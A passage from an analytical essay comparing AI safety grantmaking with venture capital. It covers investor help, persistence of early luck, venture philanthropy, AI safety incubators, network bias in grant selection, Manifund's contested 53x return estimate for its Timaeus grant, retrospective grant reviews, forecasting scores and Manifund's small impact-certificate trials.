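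A booming city might attract both airlines and good companies, so the economists adjusted for local conditions in each city in each year. The results also held for routes that opened because two airlines merged or an airline built a new hub. The effect came mainly from the lead investor, who usually works most closely with the company. In a separate survey of 306 investors, almost 90% agreed that a direct flight would make them visit more often.

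The effects are small, but they come from cutting travel by only two hours, and the total value of an investor's help could be much larger. The study also can't separate help from pressure. An investor who visits can introduce a customer, but can also ask why the product is late, and the founder has to take the question seriously because the investor may control the board. A grantmaker who visits more often can make the same introduction but has less power to insist on an answer.

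### Luck that lasts

Successful venture firms tend to stay successful. In 2005, the economists Kaplan and Schoar found a correlation of almost 0.7 between the returns of a venture fund and those of the same firm's next fund. Yet at one successful firm, the correlation between the firm's scores for its companies and their eventual returns was only 0.1. If partners can barely rank their own investments, skill at picking is unlikely to be the main reason their firm keeps succeeding.

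*The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) offers an explanation that doesn't require investors to have much skill. It compares the results of each firm's first ten investments with those of its later ones. The sample covered 46,013 investments between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE (2019), the business school where Samila works.

One extra stock-market listing among a venture capital firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate 1.6 percentage points higher among all its later ones, about 8% above the average rate. Roughly half of this difference disappeared when the economists compared only investments in the same industry, state, year and stage of growth. The rest faded as firms made more investments, but early success still predicted later success for as many as 50 investments.

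The early successes seem to have come largely from investing in the right places at the right time, which firms couldn't do consistently. The reputation they gained from these successes lasted longer. Founders will accept a lower price for their shares to get a well-known investor, and other investors invite the successful firm into later rounds, when it is easier to see which companies are doing well. Chris Dixon of Andreessen Horowitz, whom Nanda and colleagues quote, guesses that about 10% of success comes from picking companies and the rest from finding deals and persuading founders to choose his firm.

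The economists reached this explanation partly by elimination, after finding little sign that differences in how well firms pick or help companies explain why some firms stay successful. Their result is compatible with the airline study, because help can improve companies even if most firms are about equally good at providing it.

A reputation for early success helps a grantmaker less than it helps a venture capitalist, because most projects can take money from several funders and don't have to choose the most prestigious. But donors choosing an adviser can make the same mistake as founders and take early luck for skill. Suppose 50 grantmakers each make ten grants, and every grant has a 10% chance of being a hit no matter who makes it. Three or four of the grantmakers will probably have at least three hits. If donors then give them larger budgets and colleagues send them the best applicants,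 their next grants will probably look good too.

Together, these studies give donors more reason to fund help for founders than to search for a grantmaker with a talent for choosing them. Philanthropists tried a version of such help in the 1990s.

### Venture philanthropy

"Virtuous Capital", a 1997 *Harvard Business Review* article by Christine Letts, William Ryan and Allen Grossman, argued that foundations were good at paying for new ideas but neglected the organisations that had to carry them out. For example, a foundation might fund a successful trial of a tutoring programme, but not the managers and accounts department needed to run it in 50 schools.

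Sievers, in *If Pigs Had Wings*, lists the venture practices that they wanted foundations to adopt:

- work as partners with the organisations they fund
- manage risk
- agree on clear measures of performance
- plan over longer periods
- give more money and staff time to particular organisations
- link the pay of foundation staff to results.

AI safety funders could adopt most of these. The last is the hardest, because a foundation can't pay its staff for results it can't measure.

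Mark Kramer, a venture investor and foundation trustee, thought the whole comparison was dangerous. His article *Venture Capital and Philanthropy* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 1999) focuses on control. Venture investors usually control the companies they back, and often replace the managers when a company is in trouble. A foundation can give advice, but the charity may ignore it just when it matters most. Taking full control of a charity might also change the foundation's tax status.

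Funders of AI safety have more power than Kramer's argument implies, because a group that gets most of its budget from Coefficient can hardly ignore Coefficient's advice. But a funder can't easily replace a weak director and keep everyone else. It can threaten to stop funding the group, but doing so would hurt the whole team. A director who fears losing the grant may also hide problems that an adviser could have helped with.

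Kramer also pointed out that venture investors can advise many companies because, within a few years, each company has either closed or can manage without advice. Charities often need the same funders for many years, so each new one adds to the funder's work. Suppose a grantmaker takes on four organisations a year and gives each of them 60 hours of help a year. In the fifth year, helping all 20 organisations takes 1,200 of the roughly 1,330 hours that a grantmaker can spend on grants.

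Some of Kramer's other objections apply less to AI safety. He thought foundations would resist a charity's change of direction, since a foundation that paid for housing might withdraw its grant if the charity switched to counselling. AI safety funders mostly care about a broad goal, so a research team that drops one method for a better one would probably keep its funding. Kramer also complained that foundation staff often have no training in the fields they support, but many AI safety grantmakers used to do AI safety research. Fewer of them have built an organisation, which is what a new director most needs help with.

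Venture philanthropy grew quickly during the dotcom boom and then shrank. Moody (2006) interviewed over a dozen of its leading practitioners and read hundreds of pages of their documents for *The Construction and Evolution of Venture Philanthropy*. A November 2000 survey of 37 venture philanthropy organisations found that nearly three-quarters had started since January 1999. A survey of 2001 counted 42 funders, which gave just over $50 million that year, less than 0.2% of all giving by American foundations.

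After the crash, much of the technology money disappeared and practitioners found the model hard to carry out. Some renamed it "high engagement philanthropy", and many dropped the idea of an exit. In its 2000 report on the field, the fund Venture Philanthropy Partners wrote that philanthropy might be close to its greatest revolution since 1954. A year later, it called the approach "largely unproven". Several practitioners told Moody that the approach suited only some cases, such as new organisations or risky ideas. One thought it demanded so much of charities that they "would go crazy" if every funder worked this way.

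Moody set out to explain how the movement arose, and his interviews help explain its popularity. The new donors had made their money in technology, where venture capital was familiar and respected, and the movement's founders deliberately appealed to them. Donors from Anthropic may like the venture model for the same reason. But its popularity isn't evidence that it works for grants, and Moody's interviews can't show whether the movement's grantees did better than similar charities.

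### Incubators for AI safety

Grantmakers don't have time to help every founder, so funders can pay others, such as incubators, to do it. An incubator helps people start organisations, usually with initial funding, advice and a group of peers. Catalyze Impact and Halcyon Futures help people start AI safety organisations. Seldon Lab works with AI safety startups, and the venture firm Fifty Years runs 5050, a programme for scientists and engineers who want to start companies.

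Manifund and Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, created another incubator in 2026, for software startups that serve the public. The announcement, *Surplus* (Austin, 2026), appeared on 12 June. Applications closed on 24 June, and the programme was due to begin on 27 July and end on 16 October with a day of presentations to investors and donors.

*Surplus* offers each startup $100,000 under a SAFE, an agreement that converts the money into shares when the company next sells shares at a set price. The valuation used for the conversion is capped at $2 million, so the incubator gets at least 5% of the company before the new investors' shares dilute it. About ten founders take part, and they get office space, weekly mentoring, dinners with experienced founders and introductions to funders. They spend the first two weeks developing ideas and finding co-founders.

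*Find funding fast* reports that about a month after the launch, the organiser had raised $1.5 million, interviewed 20 founders and begun accepting some of them. If ten companies took part, the investments alone would cost $1 million. Later funding rounds might dilute the incubator's 5% stake in a company to 4%. Selling one such company for $25 million would then recover the $1 million.

The organisers may make a grant to founders who are committed to running a nonprofit, but they promise to try to change the founders' minds first. They argue that companies learn faster whether anyone wants their product, can raise more money, and can attract better founders by offering them shares. They also expect charities with Anthropic and OpenAI money to buy services from companies. One reader was puzzled by this preference for companies because, by their count, around half of the organisers' example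 projects are nonprofits or, in effect, nonprofit arms within for-profit companies. A website that explains AI risk to the public for free may be very valuable but has no obvious customer, so its founder might be better off with a grant.

Surplus doesn't appear to have published a list of its companies or their results, and companies this young would have few results yet. Even good results would be hard to interpret, because an incubator that picks strong founders will look successful whether or not it helps them. An incubator could test whether its help matters by selecting more founders than it has room for and admitting some of them at random. But if help raised the share of successful projects from 30% to 50%, a study would need about 90 founders in each group to detect the difference reliably, which would take nine cohorts at ten founders per cohort. Several incubators would have to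 pool their results, and agree first on what counts as a success.

Funders can give founders some useful help without running an incubator. One charity director who used to work in startups found that investors who turned him down often explained why, and sometimes named another idea they would fund. Arkose got almost no such feedback. A grantmaker who spends 15 minutes explaining a rejection could save an applicant months of work on a plan nobody will support.

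### People or projects

Venture investors often say they back people. Of the firms Gompers and colleagues surveyed, 47% called the founders or managers the most important factor in choosing a company, and 37% named something about the business, such as its product or market. In the published version of the study, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020) call the team only "somewhat more important" than the business, and note that this varies by industry and stage.

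Backing people makes sense when plans change quickly, because a good founder whose first idea fails can try another. A founder who can't hire anyone won't succeed even with an excellent plan. Manifund and Lightcone's *Surplus*, an early draft of the incubator's website, mentions another benefit, which is that the two organizations would be keen to hire founders whose projects fail. Even a project that closes after three months can show several possible employers how its founder works.

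Investors can also replace a founder who has a good idea but struggles as the company grows. Only about a third of venture-backed companies still have a founder as chief executive when they go public. Donors mostly can't replace a founder, and may have to wait for the grant to end and start again with a new organisation. They therefore have more reason than investors to choose the founder carefully at the start and to ask whether someone else could run the project.

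Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing wants to separate planning projects from running them. Grant applicants usually have to work out what the field lacks, design a project to fix it and show that they are the right people to carry it out. Few people are good at all three, and grantmakers have to judge them all at once. Miyazono wants Atlas to employ full-time "field strategists", who would look for problems that no existing organisation covers and turn them into plans that someone else could take over.

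The Institute for Progress does something similar with freelancers through its Launch Sequence, an open call for projects that prepare the world for advanced AI. People can propose a project without offering to lead it. The institute helps turn a good idea into a plan, publishes it, introduces funders and helps look for a leader. It pays $10,000 for a published proposal and $1,000 for a published idea.

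Suppose that out of 100 possible applicants, 20 have a good plan and 20 could carry one out well. If the two are unrelated, only about four people have both, so a funder that insists on both will find about four good projects. Matching each good plan with a capable leader could produce up to 20. Some leaders will do worse with a plan they didn't write, but matching still produces more good projects as long as more than one match in five succeeds.

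The ability to make a good plan and the ability to carry it out probably go together to some extent. If half of the people with good plans could also carry them out, the traditional method would find ten good projects, and matching would do better only if more than half of the matches succeeded, which may be too much to expect. A founder who chose the problem is more likely to keep going when the work gets dull, and knows which parts of the plan can change when something goes wrong. A hired leader may keep following a plan that its author would have abandoned.

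Separating the job of writing a plan from the job of carrying it out seems more useful for projects with a fairly fixed design, such as a database of AI incidents or a standard security test, than for exploratory research, where much of the job is working out what to do next. Coefficient has already moved towards writing plans itself, by designing new organisations and then looking for people to run them. But if Coefficient, the largest funder, also supplies most of the ideas, the field will have fewer chances to discover what it has missed. Paying outsiders $10,000 for a good plan costs very little compared with the salaries of the team that carries it out.

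### Choosing through personal networks

Most venture deals come through people the investor already knows or trusts, and AI safety funders find many of their grantees the same way. Referrals are useful because a colleague who worked with an applicant for a year has seen missed deadlines, arguments and changes of mind that an application form wouldn't show. The field has only a few thousand people, so a grantmaker can often find such a colleague with one message.

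Venture capital also shows how narrow these networks can become. More than 40% of American venture capitalists are thought to have a business degree from Harvard, Stanford or Chicago. Good connections don't necessarily make someone a good investor. Gompers and colleagues found that firms with many stock-market listings among their investments got their deals from similar sources to firms with few, though the more successful firms may know better people.

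A funder can overlook outsiders without being prejudiced against them. Suppose 10% of applicants would be excellent founders, and that this share is the same for insiders, who have worked with someone the funder knows, and outsiders, who haven't. Among insiders, 80% of the excellent applicants and 20% of the others get a strong reference from someone the funder trusts. An insider with a strong reference then has about a 31% chance of being excellent, while an outsider, who has no such reference, still has a 10% chance.

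Outsiders have to rely on their written proposals. Suppose 60% of excellent outsiders and 40% of the others write a good proposal. An outsider with a good proposal then has only about a 14% chance of being excellent. A funder that wants the best odds will fund every insider with a strong reference before it considers any outsider, even though the two groups are equally talented.

The funder may still be making a mistake, because other funders trust the same references. If there is a 60% chance that somebody else would have funded the insider, the grant has only about a 12% chance of adding an excellent founder to the field. An outsider with a 14% chance of being excellent and no other source of money would be the better choice.

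The funder could also pay an outsider for three months of work alongside people it trusts. This costs much less than a full grant, and a good outsider will get the kind of reference that insiders already have.

In AI safety, the people who miss out probably include those who live far from San Francisco and London, those in mid-career, and those who learned about AI risk outside effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. A critic who searched the public profiles of staff at five major AI safety funders reported that they had almost no grantmaking experience outside that movement. Public profiles can leave things out, and the critic, who had run a policy group that relied on such donors, is not neutral. Still, a grantmaker who has spent a whole career in one movement will naturally find its members easier to assess.

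People in a small field also end up judging their friends and business partners. When Seldon sought money on Manifund for a second batch of startups, Austin Chen approved the project and disclosed that Mox had been happy to host the first batch. Mox later organised an incubator with Manifund. Chen had seen the Seldon team at work, so he probably knew more about them than a stranger would. But he also had more reason to like them, and outsiders can't tell how much his knowledge and his liking for them each influenced his decision.

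### Bad judgement without bankruptcy

A venture firm that backs only its friends will eventually earn poor returns if they are bad founders, and if its returns are poor enough, it can't raise another fund. This correction is slow, because funds last about ten years and early luck can help a firm for dozens of investments. Rivals can also make money from the founders the firm overlooked.

A donor who picks badly loses only the money already given away. Dustin Moskovitz's fortune depends mainly on share prices, and would be about the same if every AI safety grant he paid for had failed. A donor's staff may lose their jobs if the donor loses confidence in them, but the donor often hears about results from those same staff and from grantees who hope for more money. Another donor who funds neglected outsiders might do a lot of good, but won't get richer from it or take any business from the first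 donor.

Mistakes in choosing whom to fund can reinforce themselves. People who get early grants gain experience and contacts, which help them get later grants. Some go on to give references, advise donors or become grantmakers. If the first funders picked well, this process gives the field more people with good judgement. If they were merely lucky, or preferred people like themselves, the next generation of grantmakers will share their blind spots, and many of their colleagues will agree with them.

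New donors could interrupt this by hiring some grantmakers from outside the field, such as people who have run science programmes or built policy organisations. These grantmakers would need about a year to learn about AI safety, and would probably make some bad grants in the meantime. An easier step is to have somebody with no ties to the applicant make the final decision, after hearing from people who know the applicant well.

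A funder can also check whether it favors its friends. It could record how it met each applicant, then later compare the results of the friends and strangers it only just decided to fund. If the strangers do better, the funder has been too easy on its friends. Keeping these records takes almost no extra work at the time of the grant, but several years later somebody has to decide which projects did well.

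## Judging results without a market price

For venture investors, a good exit shows that a bet was right, pays the people who made it and helps them raise their next fund. Donors have no sale price, so to get the same benefits they have to measure the results, reward the people who chose well and shift budgets towards them.

### Exits are slow and noisy

Exits take so long that a fund's partners often have to raise their next fund before they know how the current one has done. The price also depends on when an investor sells. An early Anthropic investor who sold in February 2026 got about a third of what the same shares were worth at the November listing.

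Luck makes results even harder to judge. Suppose one venture firm picks companies that return 10x at the ordinary rate of 4%, while a better firm manages 8%. Each invests in 20 companies, and the outcomes are independent. After all the exits, the better firm has more 10x returns only about 57% of the time. They tie 25% of the time, and the worse firm comes out ahead 18% of the time.

Venture capital results are all measured in dollars, so an investor in many funds can add up thousands of them, and the luck of individual companies partly averages out.

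### A 53-fold return on a grant

In 2026, Manifund tried to calculate what a venture investor would have earned on one of its grants. Its regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus in 2023 for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside an AI model during training. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 later that year. Coefficient made two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million.

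In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A month later, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Resolution announced $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund's calculation has three steps:

- Timaeus gets credit for 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million.
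- Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and $32 million is 53 times as much.
- The regrantors' $143,000 is therefore "worth" 53 times as much too, or $7.6 million.

That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has ever spent on regranting. But the calculation treats a grant as if it set a share price, and a grant doesn't buy a fraction of anything. In a startup's funding round, investors pay a stated sum for a stated fraction of the company, and those two numbers imply a price for the whole company. If $32 million buys a fifth of a company, the company is worth $160 million, and if it buys half, the company is worth $64 million.

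Manifund fills the gap by treating each year's donations as one round and assuming that Timaeus sold the same amount of "impact equity" every year. If that means the same number of shares, each 2023 share is worth 53 times its 2023 value. If it means the same percentage, say a fifth of the organisation each year, the 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds dilute the first donors to about half their original stake, and the return drops to 27x.

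A grant is also a cost, because the money will be spent on research. Resolution wants a staff of 40–80 within two years and needs a lot of computing power. If it could have done the same research for $80 million instead of $160 million, the world would be better off, but the 2023 donors' score would have halved. The research has barely begun, and Resolution describes its projects as bets, "all of which could fail". The $160 million is therefore closer to a large later funding round than to an exit.

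Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and on how much computing it needs.

The 20% is a guess, as Manifund more or less admits, and other guesses give very different answers. Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus, which would justify a larger share. But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes Resolution as "led by Geoffrey Irving", who was chief scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Coefficient might have paid almost as much for Irving without Timaeus.

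| Credit to Timaeus | Return, full $160 million | Value of the $143,000 | Return, guaranteed $108 million only | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13x | $1.91 million | 9x | $1.29 million |
| 20% | 53x | $7.63 million | 36x | $5.15 million |
| 50% | 133x | $19.08 million | 90x | $12.88 million |

With the guaranteed money alone, Manifund's own 20% leaves the grant slightly short of paying back the regranting budget.

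Manifund also chose the case after seeing how it turned out, and says it could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure. One success can justify a whole portfolio, but it is weak evidence that the regrantors choose well. To learn that, Manifund would have to use the same rule to score the other 200 or so projects the regrantors backed.

The price also comes from Coefficient alone, which is Resolution's only funder to start with. If Coefficient's grantmakers had doubted the plan, the same people with the same ideas might have scored close to zero. Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A group that received a constant share of that money would appear to have grown about sixfold in two years. Venture prices also rise in a boom, but other investors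 can refuse to pay them. Coefficient calls its dollar figures only a proxy for finding good opportunities.

The example does support Manifund's weaker claim that the first donation to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, did far more good than an extra donation would today. That is plausible for any group that might not have started without its first grant, regardless of the size of anyone's later budget.

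### Prevented disasters and shared credit

A better measure would count what the research achieved, but this is unusually hard in AI safety. Suppose all the field's work together cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8%. That would be an enormous achievement, but there would most likely have been no catastrophe anyway, so people who see only one version of history couldn't tell whether the work had made the difference. A charity that distributes bednets, by contrast, can compare villages that received them with villages that didn't. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets*, Scott Alexander raises the same problem for lobbying against pandemics, where success means that a pandemic "quietly fails to happen".

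Even when everyone agrees that a piece of work was good, it can be hard to divide the credit among its funders. Timaeus asked for $670,000 on Manifund for a second project and received $80,680. In a closing report, Timaeus co-founder Hoogland (2026) lists grants from the AI Security Institute, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund that supplied the rest of the organization's money. Timaeus had proposed four studies and didn't attempt all of them. Some ideas from one ended up in a paper that the AI Security Institute funded. Timaeus never built its planned detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), but other researchers independently completed a similar project. It isn't obvious how much of this the Manifund donors can take credit for.

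Game theorists divide credit with a rule called the Shapley value. Each contributor gets the average of what their arrival adds, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a project worth 90 needs both of its two funders. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds 90, so each gets 45. Under counterfactual impact, each funder would get credit for the full 90, since the project would have failed if either had been absent, and the credit would add up to 180.

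Now suppose either funder could have paid for the whole project. The first to join adds 90 and the second adds nothing, so each still gets a Shapley value of 45, even though each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Shapley values always add up to the value of the project, so they are a good way to share credit. They are less helpful to a donor deciding where to give, because they don't distinguish a project that needed the money from one that would have gone ahead anyway.

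Many funders therefore judge results by things they can count, such as papers, people trained or jobs found. Alexander points out that a founder who gets $500 for each person educated has a reason to educate each of them as little as the rules allow. Similarly, a research group that needs papers for its next grant can split one result into three papers.

Early results also mislead honest people. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* describes a study in which David Rhys-Bernard of Rethink Priorities collected 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 people about the effects of seven randomised experiments. The forecasters strongly overestimated how closely the short-run results would match the long-run ones. A grantmaker who sees a promising first year is likely to make the same mistake.

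### Looking back at old grants

The simplest substitute for an exit is to check after a few years what the grants produced. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) does this for 23 grants from two of the fund's early rounds. The fund had published its reasons for many of them, and the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and sorted the grants by outcome.

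| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. There was little information about another six, which received more than a third of the money. The success rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if they all succeeded. Sempere at first took silence as a sign of failure, but after contacting some grantees, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

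One of the more successful grants gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and thought a view would still be cheap at 30 cents, after allowing for Miles's other income. But the views matter only if some viewers become researchers or donors, or change how society treats AI, and Sempere couldn't measure that.

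Sempere found the overall result disappointing but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The categories can't show whether it was, because a grant that did three times as much good as a typical one and a grant that did 300 times as much would both count as "more successful than expected". Expectations also differ between grants, so a long shot that fails can roughly match what the funder expected, while a safe grant that does quite well can fall short.

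Even without a full evaluation, the review gave grantmakers something to look for, because people who had already done similar work before their grant did much better than the others. The fund has to be careful with that lesson, though, because selecting for earlier work favours people who can afford to work unpaid until they have proved themselves.

Sempere shared the individual assessments with some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them. The assessments were speculative, and a mistaken one could have hurt a researcher who had taken a reasonable risk. Any funder that wanted to publish its failures would face the same problem. It could publish totals for all its grants and reviews of only those made to organisations, which can usually defend themselves better than a person with a six-month grant.

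### Forecasts made in advance

A review of a grant is more informative if the grantmaker wrote down beforehand what they expected to happen. Evan Hubinger, a Manifund regrantor, gave Timaeus its first $100,000 and had mentored its founder. Manifund's account of its 2023 grants quotes him as believing the team "to be quite capable of tackling this problem". He was probably right, but his statement is consistent with either a 20% or an 80% chance of success.

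A probability can be scored with a simple formula. The Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²

over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two grantmakers forecast the same 20 grants, and six succeed. The first gives every grant a 30% chance of success and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The second gives ten grants a 50% chance, of which five succeed, and the other ten a 10% chance, of which one succeeds. Both predicted the overall success rate correctly, but the second gets a better score, 0.17, for also identifying which grants were more promising.

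Forecasts are much less useful for rare hits. If a grantmaker gives each of 50 grants a 10% chance of being a hit, the expected number of hits is five. There is a 43% chance of fewer than five even if that forecast is correct, and about a 10% chance of five or more if the true chance per grant is only 5%. A grantmaker could therefore spend several years making 50 grants and still not know whether the forecast hit rate was about right or twice the true rate.

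Grantmakers learn faster from forecasts about more common events, such as whether an AI company will be using a method in two years. But they could improve their forecasting scores by choosing easy questions, such as whether the grantee will still exist in a year. A funder can mostly prevent this by asking the same few questions about every grant and having someone other than the grantmaker judge the outcomes.

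### Counting hits

Comparing a funder's hits with everything it spent would test hits-based giving more directly. Peter Hurford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500, later raised to $2,000, for such a study. Hurford worried about survivorship bias and that a funder with poor judgement might be giving at random.

The plan was to take the 20 largest funders of foreign aid between 1975 and 2000 and pick the five that relied most on hits and the five that relied most on evidence. A volunteer would choose four large grants from each, two likely to be among its best and two likely to be average. Hurford and a colleague would then rank all 40 without knowing which funder had made each grant.

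A volunteer started in March 2017, but Hurford gave up on the plan that August. Most big foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist typically began after 2000. The question was a good one, but answering it would have required foundations to start keeping such records decades earlier.

The study hid the funder's name from the judges, which is worth copying in AI safety, where most judges know the main funders personally. Its choice of two likely hits and two average grants was weaker, because it can't show how many grants failed for each hit. A better study would sample from all of a funder's grants.

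### How impact certificates work

Reviews and forecasts can show who chose well, but they don't pay anyone. Impact certificates are meant to do both. A certificate is a tradable claim on the credit for a charitable project. Investors fund the work by buying certificates from the founder. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder buys the certificates from the investors. Paying for results after they are achieved is called retroactive funding.

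In Astral Codex Ten's example, investors pay $1 million for a project that cures malaria in Senegal. The cure is worth $5 million, so a foundation buys the certificates for $5 million, and the investors make a $4 million profit. The foundation only has to recognise a malaria project that worked, which should be easier than predicting which one will.

The foundation can save money too, provided the investors choose projects better than it does. Suppose such projects cost $1 million each and a quarter of them succeed. A foundation that can't tell which will succeed spends an average of $4 million per success. An investor whose picks succeed half the time spends $2 million. If the foundation pays the investor between $2 million and $4 million for each success, the investor makes a profit on average and the foundation spends less than it would by funding projects itself. If the investor chooses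 no better than the foundation, no price leaves both better off.

On Manifund, a project starts with an auction. If the bids reach the founder's minimum, the highest bidders get shares, which they can trade while the work goes on. Alexander's lawyer thought the certificates were unregistered securities, which meant that in the United States only fairly rich investors could buy them. Manifund later let other people take part using money they could give to charity but not withdraw.

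Alexander's list of design problems is long, and several would be serious in AI safety:

- **A dominant buyer.** If Coefficient buys most certificates and then hires a more cautious director, investors lose money on projects that are as good as before.
- **Unclear prices.** Investors can't predict what a funder will pay for "an important insight", but a fixed price per result invites founders to chase the price.
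- **A limited pot.** If a funder promises $1 million in total and investors put in $10 million, they get back 10 cents on the dollar on average, however good the projects are.
- **Unearned profits.** When everybody can see that a $1 million project is worth $5 million, the first person to buy the certificates collects the difference without having discovered anything.

The last problem could make existing work much more expensive. One of Alexander's reviewers mentioned an AI safety researcher who earns an ordinary six-figure salary but might be worth $10 million a year to a large foundation. A successful certificate market could raise the cost of funding that researcher more than tenfold without producing any more research. Certificates also give investors a reason to ignore possible harm, since a certificate's price can't fall below zero.

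### What happened when Manifund tried them

Manifund tested certificates in five small rounds, some with Manifold, the prediction market company it grew out of. The table combines Manifund's reports, including Manifund (2024), with Alexander's.

| Round | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | 18 projects, $33,220 invested | Buyers offered $31,125 in total, and three projects made a profit |
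| Open Philanthropy essay contest, 2023 | 5 essays | None of the winning essays had a certificate |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | 12 projects, $16,000 paid out | The best projects had no upfront investment |
| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2023–24 | $6,000 in prizes | No investors took an interest |
| Astral Codex Ten grants, 2024 | 12 projects, about $50,000 invested | Five funders agreed to award prizes in 2025 |

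In the first round, five judges valued each project and Astral Codex Ten offered to buy at the median. The offers totaled $21,125, and only one project was profitable until Alexander and Manifund's Austin Chen raised their offers for two they especially liked. The profitable project was a set of classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought all of it for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. Alexander's own rough calculation, based on how many students might later donate or change careers, put its value at around $100,000.

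The judges disagreed even more about a project to fund investigative journalism in India. One valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the others assigned to all 18 projects combined, but the median valuation was $1,000. The project was hard to judge partly because it wasn't finished, so the judges still had to predict its future. Alexander offered its backers a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if it succeeded. Most AI safety research would raise the same difficulty, because its value usually depends on what later researchers and AI companies do with it.

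The investors also didn't predict the judges well. They put $8,000, the largest sum in the round, into subsidies for prediction markets that the judges didn't particularly want. Nobody invested in a news site about forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. An ordinary grant could have paid his costs without any argument about the price.

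The 2024 round had more buyers, but Alexander had already given $1.35 million directly to the 33 projects he liked best, so the market was left with the ones he had turned down. Interest was low enough that Manifund gave 24 people $500 each to invest, and one of them received an extra $5,000. They helped allocate about $17,000 of the $50,000.

After these rounds, Manifund said it still hadn't found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. Evaluation also took a long time and wasn't much fun, and the Manifold team took part less each month. According to *What happened to impact markets?*, nobody signed up when one of Manifund's founders proposed a session on the subject at a conference in 2026. The conference's speakers included Paul Christiano, who helped invent the idea.

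The founder still thinks markets are the best way to coordinate large-scale giving, but accepts that the small tests failed because good investors were scarce and the system was too complicated for the sums involved. That is a reasonable explanation for the small tests, but the problem of judging unfinished work would remain even with $100 million.

The same post suggests that projects could become companies with ordinary shares. Small funders would buy the shares, and a large funder like Coefficient would pay the company a prize for good work. This avoids inventing a new financial instrument, but the large funder still has to decide how much the work was worth.

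### Is a rough score better than none?

Manifund next plans to score funders with invented dollars and publish the spreadsheets, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell did with charities in its early years. Defenders of the plan could fairly reply to the objections above that donors already compare funders by reputation and personal contacts, and that a published calculation at least lets people dispute the 20% figure.

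Even a score that is often wrong can help a donor choose between projects. Suppose 30% of projects are good, and the score is wrong for 30% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. A project with a good score then has a 50% chance of being good, compared with about 16% for a project with a bad score.

But the example assumes nobody tries to influence the score. If half of the bad projects that would have scored badly learn how to score well, a project with a good score has only about a 32% chance of being good, and the donor has learned almost nothing. A score based on later grants from Coefficient would be especially easy to work towards, because founders and small funders already know what Coefficient likes. As with speculation grants, it would also penalise anyone who funds good work that Coefficient overlooks.

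Rough scores are therefore safer for learning than for deciding who gets money. A funder can use them privately to investigate why one kind of grant keeps disappointing, without promising a bigger budget to whoever scores highest. Manifund also has a conflict of interest, because it would be scoring funders it competes with for donations, and the Timaeus calculation makes Manifund's own grant look excellent.

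### What to write down now

Hurford's study failed for lack of old records, and AI safety funders can avoid that by keeping a page on each grant from the start. It could contain:

- probabilities for the same three or four events, with dates, including at least one bad outcome
- the result that would make the grant a hit, and the chance of it
- who else had considered funding the project, and what the grantmaker thinks would have happened without the grant
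- the other sources of money for the same work, updated when the grant ends.

For Timaeus in August 2023, Hubinger might have written on the page a 70% chance that the team would produce two papers within a year, a 15% chance that a government institute or an AI company would use its methods by the end of 2025, and a 30% chance that the team would break up. These numbers are invented, but real ones would have taken him perhaps half an hour and would now be better evidence of his judgement than the 53x.

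The funder should keep similar pages for applicants it narrowly rejected. If those applicants do as well as the grantees, either the grants made little difference or the grantmaker can't tell good projects from slightly worse ones.

To judge a grant, the reviewer could ask how much the funder would have paid at the start if it had known the result. The buyers in Manifund's 2024 round agreed to a rule much like this. The answers are still opinions, but unlike Sempere's categories, they can show that one grant was worth 100 times as much as another. Two or three people should answer separately, without knowing who recommended the grant. The funder should keep the whole range of answers, because if they run from $1,000 to $50,000, readers couldn't tell from the average how little the reviewers know.

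A funder with hundreds of grants can't review them all this carefully. It could pick 30 at random, which would give a fair picture of a typical grant but would probably miss the hits. A random 30 of the 201 projects Manifund's regrantors have backed would include Timaeus only about 15% of the time. The funder should therefore also review every grant its staff nominate as a hit, then compare the combined value of the hits with the cost of all its grants.

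## Gains and losses that fall on outsiders

A funder that adds up what its grants achieved has to decide whose gains and losses to count. For a donor who wants to make AI safer, the total includes gains and losses to people who have never heard of the project.

### What profit leaves out

The social value of a project is

W = π + G − L.

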